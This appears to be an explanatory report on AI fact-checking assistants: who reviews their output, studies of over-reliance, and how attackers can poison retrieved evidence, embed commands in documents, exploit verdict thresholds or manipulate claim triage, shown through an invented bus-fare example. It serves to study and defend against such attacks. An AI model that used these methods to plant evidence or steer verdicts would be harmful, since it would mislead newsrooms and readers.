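# How people use AI fact-checking assistants, and how those assistants can be exploited

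## What AI fact-checking assistants do and what an attacker can reach

A fact-check is a published finding on whether a public claim is true, with the evidence behind it. The practice grew out of journalism about twenty years ago. In June 2026, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in 116 countries for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked the field since 2014. Far more claims circulate than these projects can examine, and AI systems now do part of the work.

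An AI fact-checking assistant helps a person check a claim by finding evidence, proposing a verdict (a label such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence) or writing an explanation that justifies the verdict. The reviewer is the person who sees this output and makes the final judgement. Engineers say there is a human in the loop when the output cannot take effect until a person has judged or approved it. That person is meant to catch the assistant's mistakes, but how well this works depends on who they are and whether a mistake leaves visible signs.

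### Who makes the final judgement

Professional fact-checkers have the most skill and the best access to sources. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) draws on ethnographies and interview studies to describe a nine-stage routine that starts with monitoring public debate and includes correcting published verdicts. The ten professionals interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) look for primary sources such as court documents and official statements, and contact officials or academics when no document settles the matter. Colleagues and editors then review the draft. One American journalist recalled redoing a check about seven times as the story changed.

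Professional fact-checkers lack time and money. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations that have signed the network's code of principles, which requires them to document each check so that others can repeat it. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. More than half had built AI tools into their work.

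Some fact-checking schemes rely on volunteer raters, with no editor overseeing them. The best-known is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X write short notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. According to X, a note appears under a post once enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful. The scoring rule, called a bridging algorithm, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that newcomers earn the right to write notes by rating other people's notes in line with the outcome those notes eventually receive. Meta runs a similar scheme. Its sign-up conditions, listed in Meta's *Community Notes*, cover age, country and the state of the account, and include no test of expertise.

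Volunteers often cite outside sources, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), but they choose what to rate and can skip anything that looks like hard work. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) compared what happened to about 2,250 posts on vaccines with survey answers about how hard each claim would be to check. Claims that looked harder to check were less likely to get a public note. Wack and colleagues attribute this to raters avoiding effort, which fits the data, but they had to infer the raters' reasons from posts and ratings.

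Ordinary readers mostly accept an AI answer without checking its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a study of 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025, found that people clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits to search pages that had one. The study covered searches in general, so the figure may understate how often people check a claim they already doubt. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) suggests that chatbot users check more often. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9% use chatbots for news at all, so that is a little under half of users, though people may overstate how often they click. Some answers also have no source to check. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) found that only 30.4% of answers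 from Grok, the chatbot that X users can summon under a post, named a source or gave a link.

### One claim, stage by stage

Suppose a post claims that bus fares in Harbourton, an invented city, have doubled since 2020. The standard card fare has risen 40%, from $2.00 to $2.80. The paper ticket, which drivers sell to the few passengers without a card, has gone from $2.00 to $4.00. A careful checker would refute the claim but mention that the paper ticket price has doubled.

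*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) describes the usual automated system, which detects claims, retrieves evidence, reaches a verdict and explains it. Practitioners have added a matching step, which compares a claim with those that someone has already checked.

To spot claims, the assistant scans posts, articles or a live debate and flags sentences that are specific and important enough to check. A Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that one such tool seemed to pick out figures and superlatives, so it would probably flag "doubled since 2020". An attacker can avoid this by rewording the claim ("remember when you could afford the bus?"), which drops the number but keeps the insinuation. They can also bury the claim under hundreds of other checkable ones. Reviewers can easily see a flood of claims in the queue, but a missing claim is much harder to notice because they don't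 see what the assistant left out. The newsroom may learn of it only when a colleague or a member of the public sends it in. The professionals interviewed did not worry much about errors at this stage, since they could fall back on other tools and public tip lines.

The assistant then looks for an earlier check of the same claim. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) points out that this saves people from repeating work. If a local newspaper once confirmed that the price of the paper ticket had doubled, and a new post copies the wording of that claim, the assistant may return the old verdict, "supported", for a claim that most readers will take to be about the ordinary fare. The poster can do this without access to any computer system. Kekatos and colleagues note that automated matching has no stated criterion for when two claims are the same. A reviewer who sees only the label,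 and doesn't open the old article, won't know which ticket it was about.

At this point a professional fact-checker would establish which ticket, which years and which passengers the claim refers to. Automated systems largely lack this step, so the ambiguity affects every later step.

Outsiders can probably interfere most with retrieval, the search for documents that bear on the claim. The best document here is the transit agency's fare table. Warren and colleagues observe that automated systems tend to rely on secondary sources such as Wikipedia and news articles, whereas professionals go to the original. Someone who wants a false verdict can put up a page that looks like local news and reports a standard fare of $4.00. This is called evidence poisoning, which means adding or altering documents so that an assistant retrieves them and reaches a wrong verdict. An attacker can also crowd out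 the real fare table so that it ranks too low for the assistant to use. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists both kinds of attack. A professional who phones the agency will discover the error, and so will a volunteer who takes the bus in Harbourton. A reader elsewhere who gets a fluent answer with three links and opens none of them has no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

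Next the assistant weighs the documents against the claim and issues a label. An outsider can rarely tamper with the model itself, but the model processes whatever documents are retrieved. Wei and colleagues warn that a language model takes in its instructions and the untrusted text together, so a document can contain commands as well as false facts. An insider could also change the settings or the list of trusted sites. The label doesn't show whether any of this has happened. Kekatos and colleagues argue that without a record of which document determined the label, a confident mistake looks the same as a correct answer.

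A reviewer would hope the explanation reveals the flaw. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024) describes systems that write the explanation before reaching a verdict, systems that reach the verdict first and write an explanation to match, and systems that produce the two independently. In the last two kinds, a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the verdict has sensible grounds. In the Harbourton example, the explanation might read: "Official figures show that a ticket costing $2.00 in 2020 now costs $4.00." This is true of the paper ticket. A professional who checks the text against the fare table will see the problem, but a hurried reader will notice only that it cites official figures. Explanations can also help attackers, and *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack whose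 designers used them to work out what false evidence to plant.

We mostly have to infer from how these reviewers work whether they would notice in practice. Liu and colleagues surveyed 53 attacks on automated fact-checking and concluded that researchers had done little to find out whether the attacks would get past a human.

### Attack surface and threat model

An assistant's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider or insider can influence what the assistant or the reviewer sees. In Harbourton, it includes the wording of the post, the archive of old checks, every web page a search might return, and the screen where the reviewer reads the answer.

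The attack surface has grown. ClaimBuster, a 2017 system described in *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), chained together a claim monitor, a spotter, a matcher and a checker. Much of the research that followed used FEVER, a 2018 collection of claims that systems had to check against a fixed set of Wikipedia pages, so a false document could get in only if a researcher put it there. Newer assistants are agents, language models that split a claim into questions, choose tools, search the open web and combine the answers. An agent might ask what the card fare was in 2020, what it is now and which ticket most passengers buy. This is closer to what a professional fact-checker does, and it might well clear up the confusion over the paper ticket. But it also replaces one search with three, and anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence each of them. Wei and colleagues add the agent's plan,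 its tools, its memory and the messages between cooperating agents to the list of possible targets.

No one can defend a system against every possible attack, so security researchers write a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. A threat model for Harbourton might describe a rival of the mayor who wants the assistant to return the verdict "supported", can publish web pages but cannot edit the newsroom's archive, and sees only the assistant's public answers. Researchers call this limited view black-box access; an attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's inner workings. Most of the attacks on claims that Liu and colleagues surveyed assume black-box access. Another threat model might describe an employee who can edit the archive and wants to embarrass the newsroom. An assistant that resists the rival may fail against the employee, so a measure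 of robustness means little unless readers know which attacker the testers assumed.

### Three harms, with or without an attacker

The obvious harm is that the reviewer accepts a false verdict, as when the assistant labels the Harbourton claim "supported" and an editor publishes it. This is called over-reliance, and it can happen even in a careful newsroom. In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) review research on AI in journalism and argue that editorial judgement gradually shifts towards language models through everyday use, without anyone explicitly deciding that it should. They also cite evidence that people find it difficult to override incorrect outputs.

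A reviewer can also reject a correct verdict, which is under-reliance. An attacker can cause this without changing the verdict, for instance by spreading a story that the transit agency paid for the assistant. Inconsistent output may also lead to under-reliance. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026), 22 lay readers checked statistics in an article. Their trust in the AI grew when several tools agreed and fell when the AI's answers were inconsistent. An attacker who makes an assistant answer inconsistently on a few claims could perhaps reduce trust in its other verdicts, though the study involved no attacks.

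Over-relying on an assistant can lead a reader to believe an inaccurate post or doubt an accurate one, errors that Wack and Warren call incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. If Harbourton's fares really had doubled and a poisoned page produced the verdict "refuted", a reader who over-relied on the assistant would doubt a true claim. Many of the posts people check may be accurate. Among the posts that X users asked Grok about and that got a true or false answer, Grok judged 51.4% to be true.

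An attacker may be just as satisfied if a verdict never appears or appears late, and can achieve this by flooding the queue or through hostile rating. Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggest that a small fraction of bad raters can keep helpful notes from ever appearing. Wack and colleagues cite estimates that a note attached within 12 hours of a post cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after 47 hours does very little. The average helpful note takes 26 hours, so delaying it by another day would leave it with little effect.

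All of these harms can happen without an attacker. An assistant might make an honest error, calling a claim supported because it read the wrong row of a genuine fare table or relied on a table that was right last year. The error is induced if the assistant gives the same answer because someone planted a page. Wei and colleagues treat faults in a model's own reasoning separately from manipulated input, but the reviewer sees the same label and the same confident paragraph in both cases.

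Honest errors occur wherever the model is weak, and a better model should make fewer of them. An attacker induces errors on the particular claims they care about, and those errors can recur for as long as the planted page stays up. An assistant that is right about 95 ordinary claims in 100 may still be wrong every time about the one that the mayor's rival has targeted. To tell which kind of error it is looking at, a newsroom has to know which documents the assistant retrieved and which of them determined the verdict. Kekatos and colleagues found that automated fact-checkers generally don't record this.

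## AI tools in the hands of professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers use AI mainly to find claims and evidence. More than half of the respondents to the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had adopted AI tools, but the survey doesn't distinguish newsrooms that transcribe speeches with AI from those that let it propose verdicts. Full Fact, a British charity, checks claims and also licenses its software. Over 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use its tools every day, in three languages. The software has located a passage of vaccine misinformation in a two-hour podcast. It has also found several MPs repeating one misleading claim about migrant numbers, so that Full Fact could ask them to correct the record.

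Lack of money is one reason to automate. Ryan notes that three-quarters of the fact-checkers in the network's survey said they were financially vulnerable or in crisis. At GlobalFact, the field's annual conference, the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, said AI-generated summaries had helped undercut fact-checkers' business models, as Jacobson reported in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (2026).

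Some fact-checkers build their own tools. *Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026) describes a team at the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, a think-tank, that develops software in Abuja, Nigeria, for Dubawa, a west African fact-checking project. The team designs the tools for local media and the public, with a particular focus on African news. There are good reasons to do this locally. In *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022), fact-checkers named obstacles that included language and transcription problems and a shortage of existing fact-checks. That shortage leaves little for a tool to work with if it checks new claims by matching them to old verdicts.

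### RealTiCheck and claims less than a day old

Fact-checkers spend much of their time on claims from the last news cycle, for which there may be little evidence, and what exists keeps changing. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a tool built for this situation. It searches the web for news related to a claim, uses language models for narrow reading tasks, and combines the evidence into a verdict that the existing evidence either supports the claim or doesn't. The second verdict doesn't necessarily mean the claim is false, because a true claim that no reporter has yet written about can get the same label as an invented one.

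Restricting the search to mainstream news improved the tool's score by 5.9%, restricting it to documents relevant to the claim improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. So irrelevant documents seem to have lowered the score more than disreputable ones. This fits earlier research cited by Warren and colleagues, in which journalists trying another tool judged only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved to be relevant.

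With its best settings, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 out of a possible 1 on standard test collections, higher than comparable earlier systems. F1 combines precision (the share of claims labeled "supported" that really are supported) with recall (the share of supported claims that the tool labels "supported"). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores across all labels, weighting each equally, so a score of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of the tool's answers were correct.

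Test collections contain old claims, so Arya and colleagues also ran a trial. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers checked 174 claims, none more than 24 hours old, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the tool's. The results depended on a setting called the evidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, precision for "supported" was 0.88, so the professionals did not back about one in eight of the claims that the tool labeled supported. A threshold of 25% gave the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for the same label. The researchers tried all the thresholds on the same 174 claims, so a newsroom that had to choose its threshold in advance might get somewhat worse results.

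The professionals sometimes disagreed. The tool's F1 for "supported" was 0.87 on claims where they were unanimous, compared with 0.83 overall. Some of its apparent errors were therefore on claims where no single verdict could have matched every professional's. But the improvement is small, and the tool still made mistakes on the unanimous claims, so disagreement among the professionals can't explain most of its errors.

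AI tools can help fact-checkers with triage, the sorting of claims by how urgently they need a person's attention. According to pressetext's *KI-Tool "RealTiCheck" überprüft Behauptungen*, RealTiCheck is meant to let fact-checkers concentrate on claims that call for more judgement and experience. To do that, the tool has to recognise which claims those are. It might refer every claim with mixed evidence to a fact-checker, but mixed news coverage is not the same as disagreement among experts. If ten newspapers repeat the same mistake, the evidence can look one-sided and the claim easy, so nobody with the relevant experience looks at it.

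The threshold also affects how many articles an attacker has to plant. Suppose that the threshold is the share of retrieved articles that must support a claim, and that the search on Harbourton bus fares returns nine honest articles, none of which says that the fare has doubled. With a 25% threshold, three planted articles are enough to turn the verdict to "supported", since three is a quarter of twelve. With a 75% threshold, the attacker needs 27. A higher threshold, however, makes it easier to discredit a true claim. If all nine honest articles support the claim, an attacker needs four planted denials to defeat it at the 75% threshold and 28 at 25%.

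No setting protects against both attackers. Arya and colleagues suggest that newsrooms might favour few false positives in routine work and high recall during high-stakes events. High recall means a low threshold, so a false "supported" would be easiest to obtain on election night, when it may be most valuable to an attacker. The mainstream-news filter should make planting much harder, because three articles in established newspapers are difficult to arrange. But in Harbourton it would also exclude the best evidence, a table on the transit agency's website.

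The trial measured how closely RealTiCheck and the professional fact-checkers agreed. It does not show whether seeing the tool's answer would help fact-checkers reach better verdicts or only faster ones.

### What fact-checkers want to see

The fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations they could use to repeat the check themselves. An explanation should trace how the system got from the claim to the verdict, point to specific evidence, and show where the system is uncertain or lacks information. In the Harbourton case, the explanation "official figures show that fares have doubled" does none of this. A useful explanation would give the fare table's rows for the card fare in 2020 and today, and add that the system found no figures on how many passengers still buy paper tickets.

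The interviewers noticed that participants were sensitive to the confidence scores some tools display. A bare "82% confident" is hard to act on because a fact-checker can't tell from it what to do about the other 18%. A note such as "Seven of nine articles support this, and five of the seven quote the same press release" would give them somewhere to start.

Existing explanation methods often depend on material that a fact-checker with a new claim doesn't have. Some systems summarise a fact-checking article, which someone must already have written. Others justify a verdict by showing similar claims that people have labelled, and those may not exist either. Warren and colleagues conclude that such methods are of limited use on new claims, where professionals most need help. They also cite an experiment in which written explanations helped lay readers identify false information but made no difference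 to journalists.

Developers could have learned much of this earlier by asking fact-checkers. Researchers had drawn up eight criteria for a good fact-checking explanation, including that it be impartial and free of redundancy, but these were based on what the systems' builders considered satisfactory.

### Why editors don't publish AI drafts

After reaching a verdict, a fact-checker has to write it up. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025), a study whose contributors include staff of fact-checking organisations in Britain, Spain and Italy, tested whether AI could do this writing. The researchers first interviewed four experts from leading fact-checking organisations, most of whom did not know of any suitable tool. All four expected AI to invent content. One had seen language models make up arguments and web addresses to justify a verdict that the evidence plainly contradicted.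 Another said that the models confused summarising the evidence with arguing from it, and would struggle to separate what a speaker said from what the speaker implied.

The team then built QRAFT, which imitates a small newsroom. One AI agent takes notes on each piece of evidence and plans an outline, and a second writes the draft. A third acts as editor, asking the writer ten questions about anything unclear and then listing changes. This can repeat for up to five rounds. A person has to supply the claim, the verdict and the evidence, so QRAFT doesn't have to determine whether the claim or the evidence is true.

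QRAFT beat the other AI systems on automatic measures of quality. In a harder test, fact-checkers read articles on 12 claims about climate change without knowing who or what had written them. MBZUAI's *New agentic framework tests whether AI can write fact-checking articles* reports that they ranked the articles by human experts first and QRAFT's second, and said QRAFT's would need substantial editing before publication. Twelve claims on one subject is a small sample. The agents also ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, which are now well out of date, so a current system would surely write a better draft.

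QRAFT starts from a fixed conclusion, like the assistants that write an explanation to match a verdict. This is the main danger, and better writing might not remove it. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a research competition that added article writing to its tasks this year, takes the same approach and calls it "verdict-anchored". The approach is reasonable when a professional has already done the checking. But if the verdict comes from an assistant that was misled by a poisoned page, the polished article will defend a mistake, and an editor reading it for style and clarity may find nothing to correct.

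News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI* reports that Full Fact does not publish AI-written text because that text would itself need fact-checking. Journalists write every article, and colleagues review it.

### Caulfield's overnight run

In November 2026, Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, published *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026). He describes giving a new AI agent 82 photos that were circulating on X. Overnight, it wrote a check for each one, with links to its sources. Caulfield predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that handles claims in batches.

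In one example, a post presented a picture as Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying the video game San Andreas as children in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also spotted copies of the game's Xbox edition on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that this edition would not reach North American shops until June 2005. A reviewer can confirm both points in a few minutes by following the links. This is much closer to what Warren and colleagues' interviewees asked for than a label with a confidence score is, and the experts who distrusted AI in 2025 had not seen anything like it.

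This is still the builder's own assessment. Caulfield read all 82 checks and called them brilliant, but gives no count of errors. Fact-checkers graded QRAFT's articles blind, but no independent fact-checker did the same for these checks. Circulating photos also suit an agent that works online, because earlier copies can usually be found there, whereas checking the Harbourton claim might require a call to the transit agency. Many of the checks relied on older fact-checking work, in some cases because somebody had debunked the same photo ten years before. Caulfield rightly says that this is normal and valuable, but it also means that the agent depends on people continuing to publish new fact-checks.

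Caulfield concedes that the output "requires human validation", so the disagreement with more cautious fact-checkers is about how much validation is enough. Full Fact publishes at most ten full checks a day, according to *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, a 2025 article for Poynter. A reviewer who wanted to review 82 checks in a four-hour morning would have just under three minutes for each. That is enough time to open one or two links, but not to look for evidence that the agent missed. A reviewer who has just approved 60 good checks also has little reason to suspect the next one. If an attacker had planted a source for the 61st, a professional working at that speed might be no better protected than an ordinary reader.

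### How image tools mislead in both directions

Fact-checkers have several tools for deciding whether a picture is genuine, and each can make them believe a fake or reject a real photograph.

Reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture. If a photo said to show today's flood appears in a news report from 2019, the claim is false. If the search finds nothing, a fact-checker may conclude that the picture is new and therefore authentic, but a picture newly generated with AI has no earlier copies either. A match can also mislead, because the oldest copy found may not be the original and its caption may be wrong.

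One of Caulfield's cases shows why fact-checkers need to know a photo's context as well as whether it was altered. A post claimed that the wrestler and actor John Cena had gone out in a red floral dress. The agent traced the picture to a press photo from February 2023 by matching the paper in Cena's hand, a truck's taillight and the pattern on a wall. Someone had added the dress, but in the original Cena was wearing a checked miniskirt and heeled boots because he was on a film set. A fact-checker who stopped at "this picture is altered" might have told readers that Cena had worn nothing like that, and one who found the original without its caption might have believed the post.

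Watermark readers look for a hidden signal that some AI companies build into the images their tools produce. The best-known of these signals is Google DeepMind's SynthID. Caulfield's agent could not read it, so Caulfield added the watermark check by hand to a few of the results, which took about thirty seconds. One was a picture of President Kennedy having a back brace fastened, in a post claiming the brace had caused his death. The picture carried the watermark, which showed that someone had made or edited it with a participating company's AI, but not which part. Kennedy did wear a brace, and an auction house has published a different photograph of him in one. Whether the brace contributed to his death is disputed, according to a medical review that the fact-check cites. A reviewer who took the watermark as proof that the whole post was false would have rejected the true claim that Kennedy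 wore a brace along with the fake picture.

A fact-checker can infer even less from a missing watermark, since many image generators don't add one. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could also run it through an editing tool that adds a watermark and circulate the copy. A detector would correctly find the watermark, but people would wrongly conclude that the photograph was fake. A fact-checker who got the original file from the photographer would discover the trick, but one who had only the copy from social media might not.

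AI-image detectors estimate from a picture whether a machine made it. TrueMedia's *Tools* describes a platform at Georgetown University that combines several detectors. It states that no detection system is perfectly accurate and that a person checks every decision a model makes. Even a good detector raises many false alarms when most pictures are real. Suppose a newsroom tests 1,000 images, of which 100 are AI-made, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It will flag 95 of the fakes and miss five, but it will also flag 45 of the 900 real photographs, so almost a third of its warnings will be wrong. A hurried editor might then withhold a news agency's real photograph of an important event.

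### The claims a professional never sees

Fact-checkers can question a doubtful verdict or watermark, but they can't question a claim that the software never shows them. Before they see anything, somebody has decided which accounts and broadcasts the software monitors. The software has then transcribed speech, picked out the sentences that count as claims, set aside those that seem to match an old check, and ranked the rest. At Full Fact, according to the Poynter article, the technology narrows the pool to several dozen claims, and people choose from those.

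Editors have always turned down most claims. *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) describes how news desk editors choose which ones to check. They look for claims that affect many people and could do serious harm. They leave out opinions and anything that records can't settle, and they hesitate to check a false post with a single share, because doing so might give it an audience. A colleague can challenge a decision like that in the morning meeting, but a claim that software has already removed never comes up there.

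AI tools can misjudge which claims are checkable and which are worth checking. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to filter uncheckable claims out of a research dataset, and it wrongly discarded a significant number of checkable ones. Newer models should do much better, but choosing what to check also involves values, and a stronger model won't necessarily fix that part of the problem. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* notes that systems commonly look for claims whose truth would interest the general public, and that the public tends to think misinformation about minorities is less worth checking than misinformation about the majority. A tool that has learned from such judgements may consistently rank a rumour about a small immigrant community below one about petrol prices, even if nobody in the newsroom chose that policy.

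Sorrentino and colleagues divide editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, the standing to say what is known, and responsibility for the result. When a newsroom relies on a ranking threshold in a supplier's software, it gives up part of its right to decide what gets published but remains fully responsible for the result.

This makes triage itself a target. An attacker who wants a claim to go unchecked needs only a rough idea of how the software prioritises claims, not access to the newsroom's systems. If it ranks claims by reach, spreading a rumour across hundreds of small posts may keep each one below the cutoff, at least until the software groups them together. With a tool like RealTiCheck, a few planted articles might move a claim into the "supported" category, which a busy fact-checker does not plan to review. Campaigns that flood newsrooms with requests can also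 leave claims unchecked.

Shared software could make such an attack more rewarding. Arya and colleagues cite research that found that only 6.5% of the claims checked by the American fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact matched between 2016 and 2022. They treat this as a failure of coordination. It does leave gaps, but it also suggests that the two newsrooms chose claims independently, so one could still check a claim that the other overlooked. If dozens of organisations rely on the same filter, a rumour that gets past it in one newsroom may well get past it in the rest.

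The obvious precaution is to have someone read a random sample of the claims the filter discards. Suppose it discards 500 claims a day and a fact-checker reads 20 of them. If 5% of the discarded claims should have been kept, perhaps because the filter mishandles a dialect, each day's sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and the newsroom will probably notice within a week. But if an attacker has got the filter to discard a single claim, the sample has a 4% chance of including it.

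## Experiments on people who use AI fact-checks

Researchers test how an assistant affects its users by showing its output to some people, showing others something different or nothing, and comparing how well they judge the same claims. Most participants so far have been members of the public, many of them recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. None of these experiments involved an attacker. Most of the assistants' mistakes were unintended, though in some cases the researchers had a model argue for a wrong answer.

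An assistant may help people judge the claims it gets right and mislead them about the claims it gets wrong. If the two effects are similar in size, people's average accuracy will hardly change, so looking at the two groups of claims separately is more informative.

### Explanations or search results

In the summer of 2023, Si, Goyal and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's explanation could replace reading search results (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, 2023). They paid 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were false, and all were hard to judge because they came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players.

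The participants were split into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program, and the third instead saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. The fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw contrastive explanations, which were a pair of GPT-3.5 texts giving first the case that the claim was true and then the case that it was false.

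GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. People judged 59% of claims correctly with no help, 73% with passages to read and 74% with an explanation from GPT-3.5. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, and reading the passages took two and a half. Explanations therefore look better overall, but the comparison changes when the results are split by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right.

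| What people saw | Their accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Their accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanations | 73% | 56% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help and worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they mostly didn't notice a difference. Many said they trusted the explanation because it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who did overrule a wrong explanation usually did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, but its explanation included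 details that confirmed the claim.

Contrastive explanations largely eliminated this over-reliance but introduced some under-reliance. Readers made fewer mistakes on the claims GPT-3.5 had got wrong and more on those it had got right. They had to decide which of two texts to believe, one arguing for the claim and one against it, and GPT-3.5 could write a persuasive case for the wrong side. For example, when arguing against the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for games won, the model correctly put him fifth, but when arguing for it, the model wrote "third". Most people chose whichever side seemed stronger or, when both texts gave the same answer, accepted that answer.

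It is less clear whether passages protect someone who has also seen a verdict. Si and colleagues write in their introduction that showing both significantly reduced over-reliance, but their test found no significant difference between 43% and 35%. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

### Why catching 90% of false headlines didn't help

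*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, much larger experiment, in which a representative sample of 2,159 Americans looked at 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each of these two sets of participants, one group saw no fact-checks, one saw fact-checks by people, one saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and one could click a button to reveal ChatGPT's fact-checks.

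The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points. This is more useful than measuring only belief in false headlines, because a fact-checker that makes people doubt everything will reduce that belief without helping anyone tell true from false.

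ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, the 90% reported in the study's summary. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed three, called four false and said it was unsure about the other 13, typically answering that the event was possible but that it had no information. It gave a correct, definite verdict on 21 of the 40 headlines.

ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve discernment. It was 4.5 points lower among people who had to see them than among people who saw no fact-checks, a difference small enough to be chance, and it hardly changed among people who could choose whether to see them. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely because people became 16 points more likely to believe true headlines. Belief in false headlines stayed about the same. ChatGPT confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, so it had little chance of matching that gain.

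The harm came from two kinds of headline. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it labeled them unsure. The rise may have occurred because participants had seen ChatGPT reject one headline after another and took "unsure" as a sign that a headline might be true. That would have been a reasonable guess, since 13 of the 15 headlines labeled unsure were true, but it would have been wrong for the other two.

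DeVerna and colleagues found these effects in an analysis they had not planned in advance, using four true headlines and two false ones. Distrust of AI may also account for part of the gap with human fact-checks, because participants who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks knew their source, while those who saw human fact-checks were not told that people had written them.

People who could choose whether to see the fact-checks opened either nearly all of them or very few. They were more likely to believe a false headline when they opened its fact-check, even if ChatGPT had correctly labelled the headline false. People may have opened fact-checks mainly for headlines they were already inclined to believe, so this doesn't show that the fact-checks increased their belief. Still, the result means a platform can't judge whether such a feature works by how often people open the fact-checks.

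Both experiments used models that are now very old. A current assistant that searches the news would confirm many more true headlines, which should remove much of the harm that DeVerna and colleagues found. When it still calls a true story false or declines to answer, readers may well react the same way.

### What links and contradictions do

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the links that most chatbots now attach to their answers help people notice mistakes. The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and people accepted the wrong answer in nine of them. They then asked everyone to repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was mistaken. People changed their answer in three of 47 tasks and became more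 confident in 19.

In the main experiment, 308 Americans each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies using GPT-4o and the AI search engine Perplexity. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one explanation supporting the right answer and another supporting the wrong one. Theta was designed to be right half the time, which participants did not know. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, three links, or both.

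When Theta was wrong, people agreed with it 78% of the time if it gave only an answer, 83% if it added an explanation, and 68% if it added links. When Theta was right, they agreed 67% of the time with only an answer, 78% with an explanation, and 73% with links. Explanations therefore made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right, while links made them more likely to judge correctly in both cases. But when Theta gave both an explanation and links, people accepted 77% of its wrong answers, almost as many as when it gave neither.

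These rates are high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The differences between the kinds of reply are a better guide to other situations than the rates themselves.

Most participants (189 of 308) clicked no links in the four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who saw links and ignored them. This difference may exist because more careful people are more likely to click. Those who clicked still got most of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were genuine and mostly accurate.

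Links can also reassure people who don't open them. Several participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, or that missing links were a warning sign. On average, links made people more confident in their final answer even when Theta was wrong. That confidence may be justified when an honest assistant cites good sources, but readers who don't open the links can't tell whether the sources are good.

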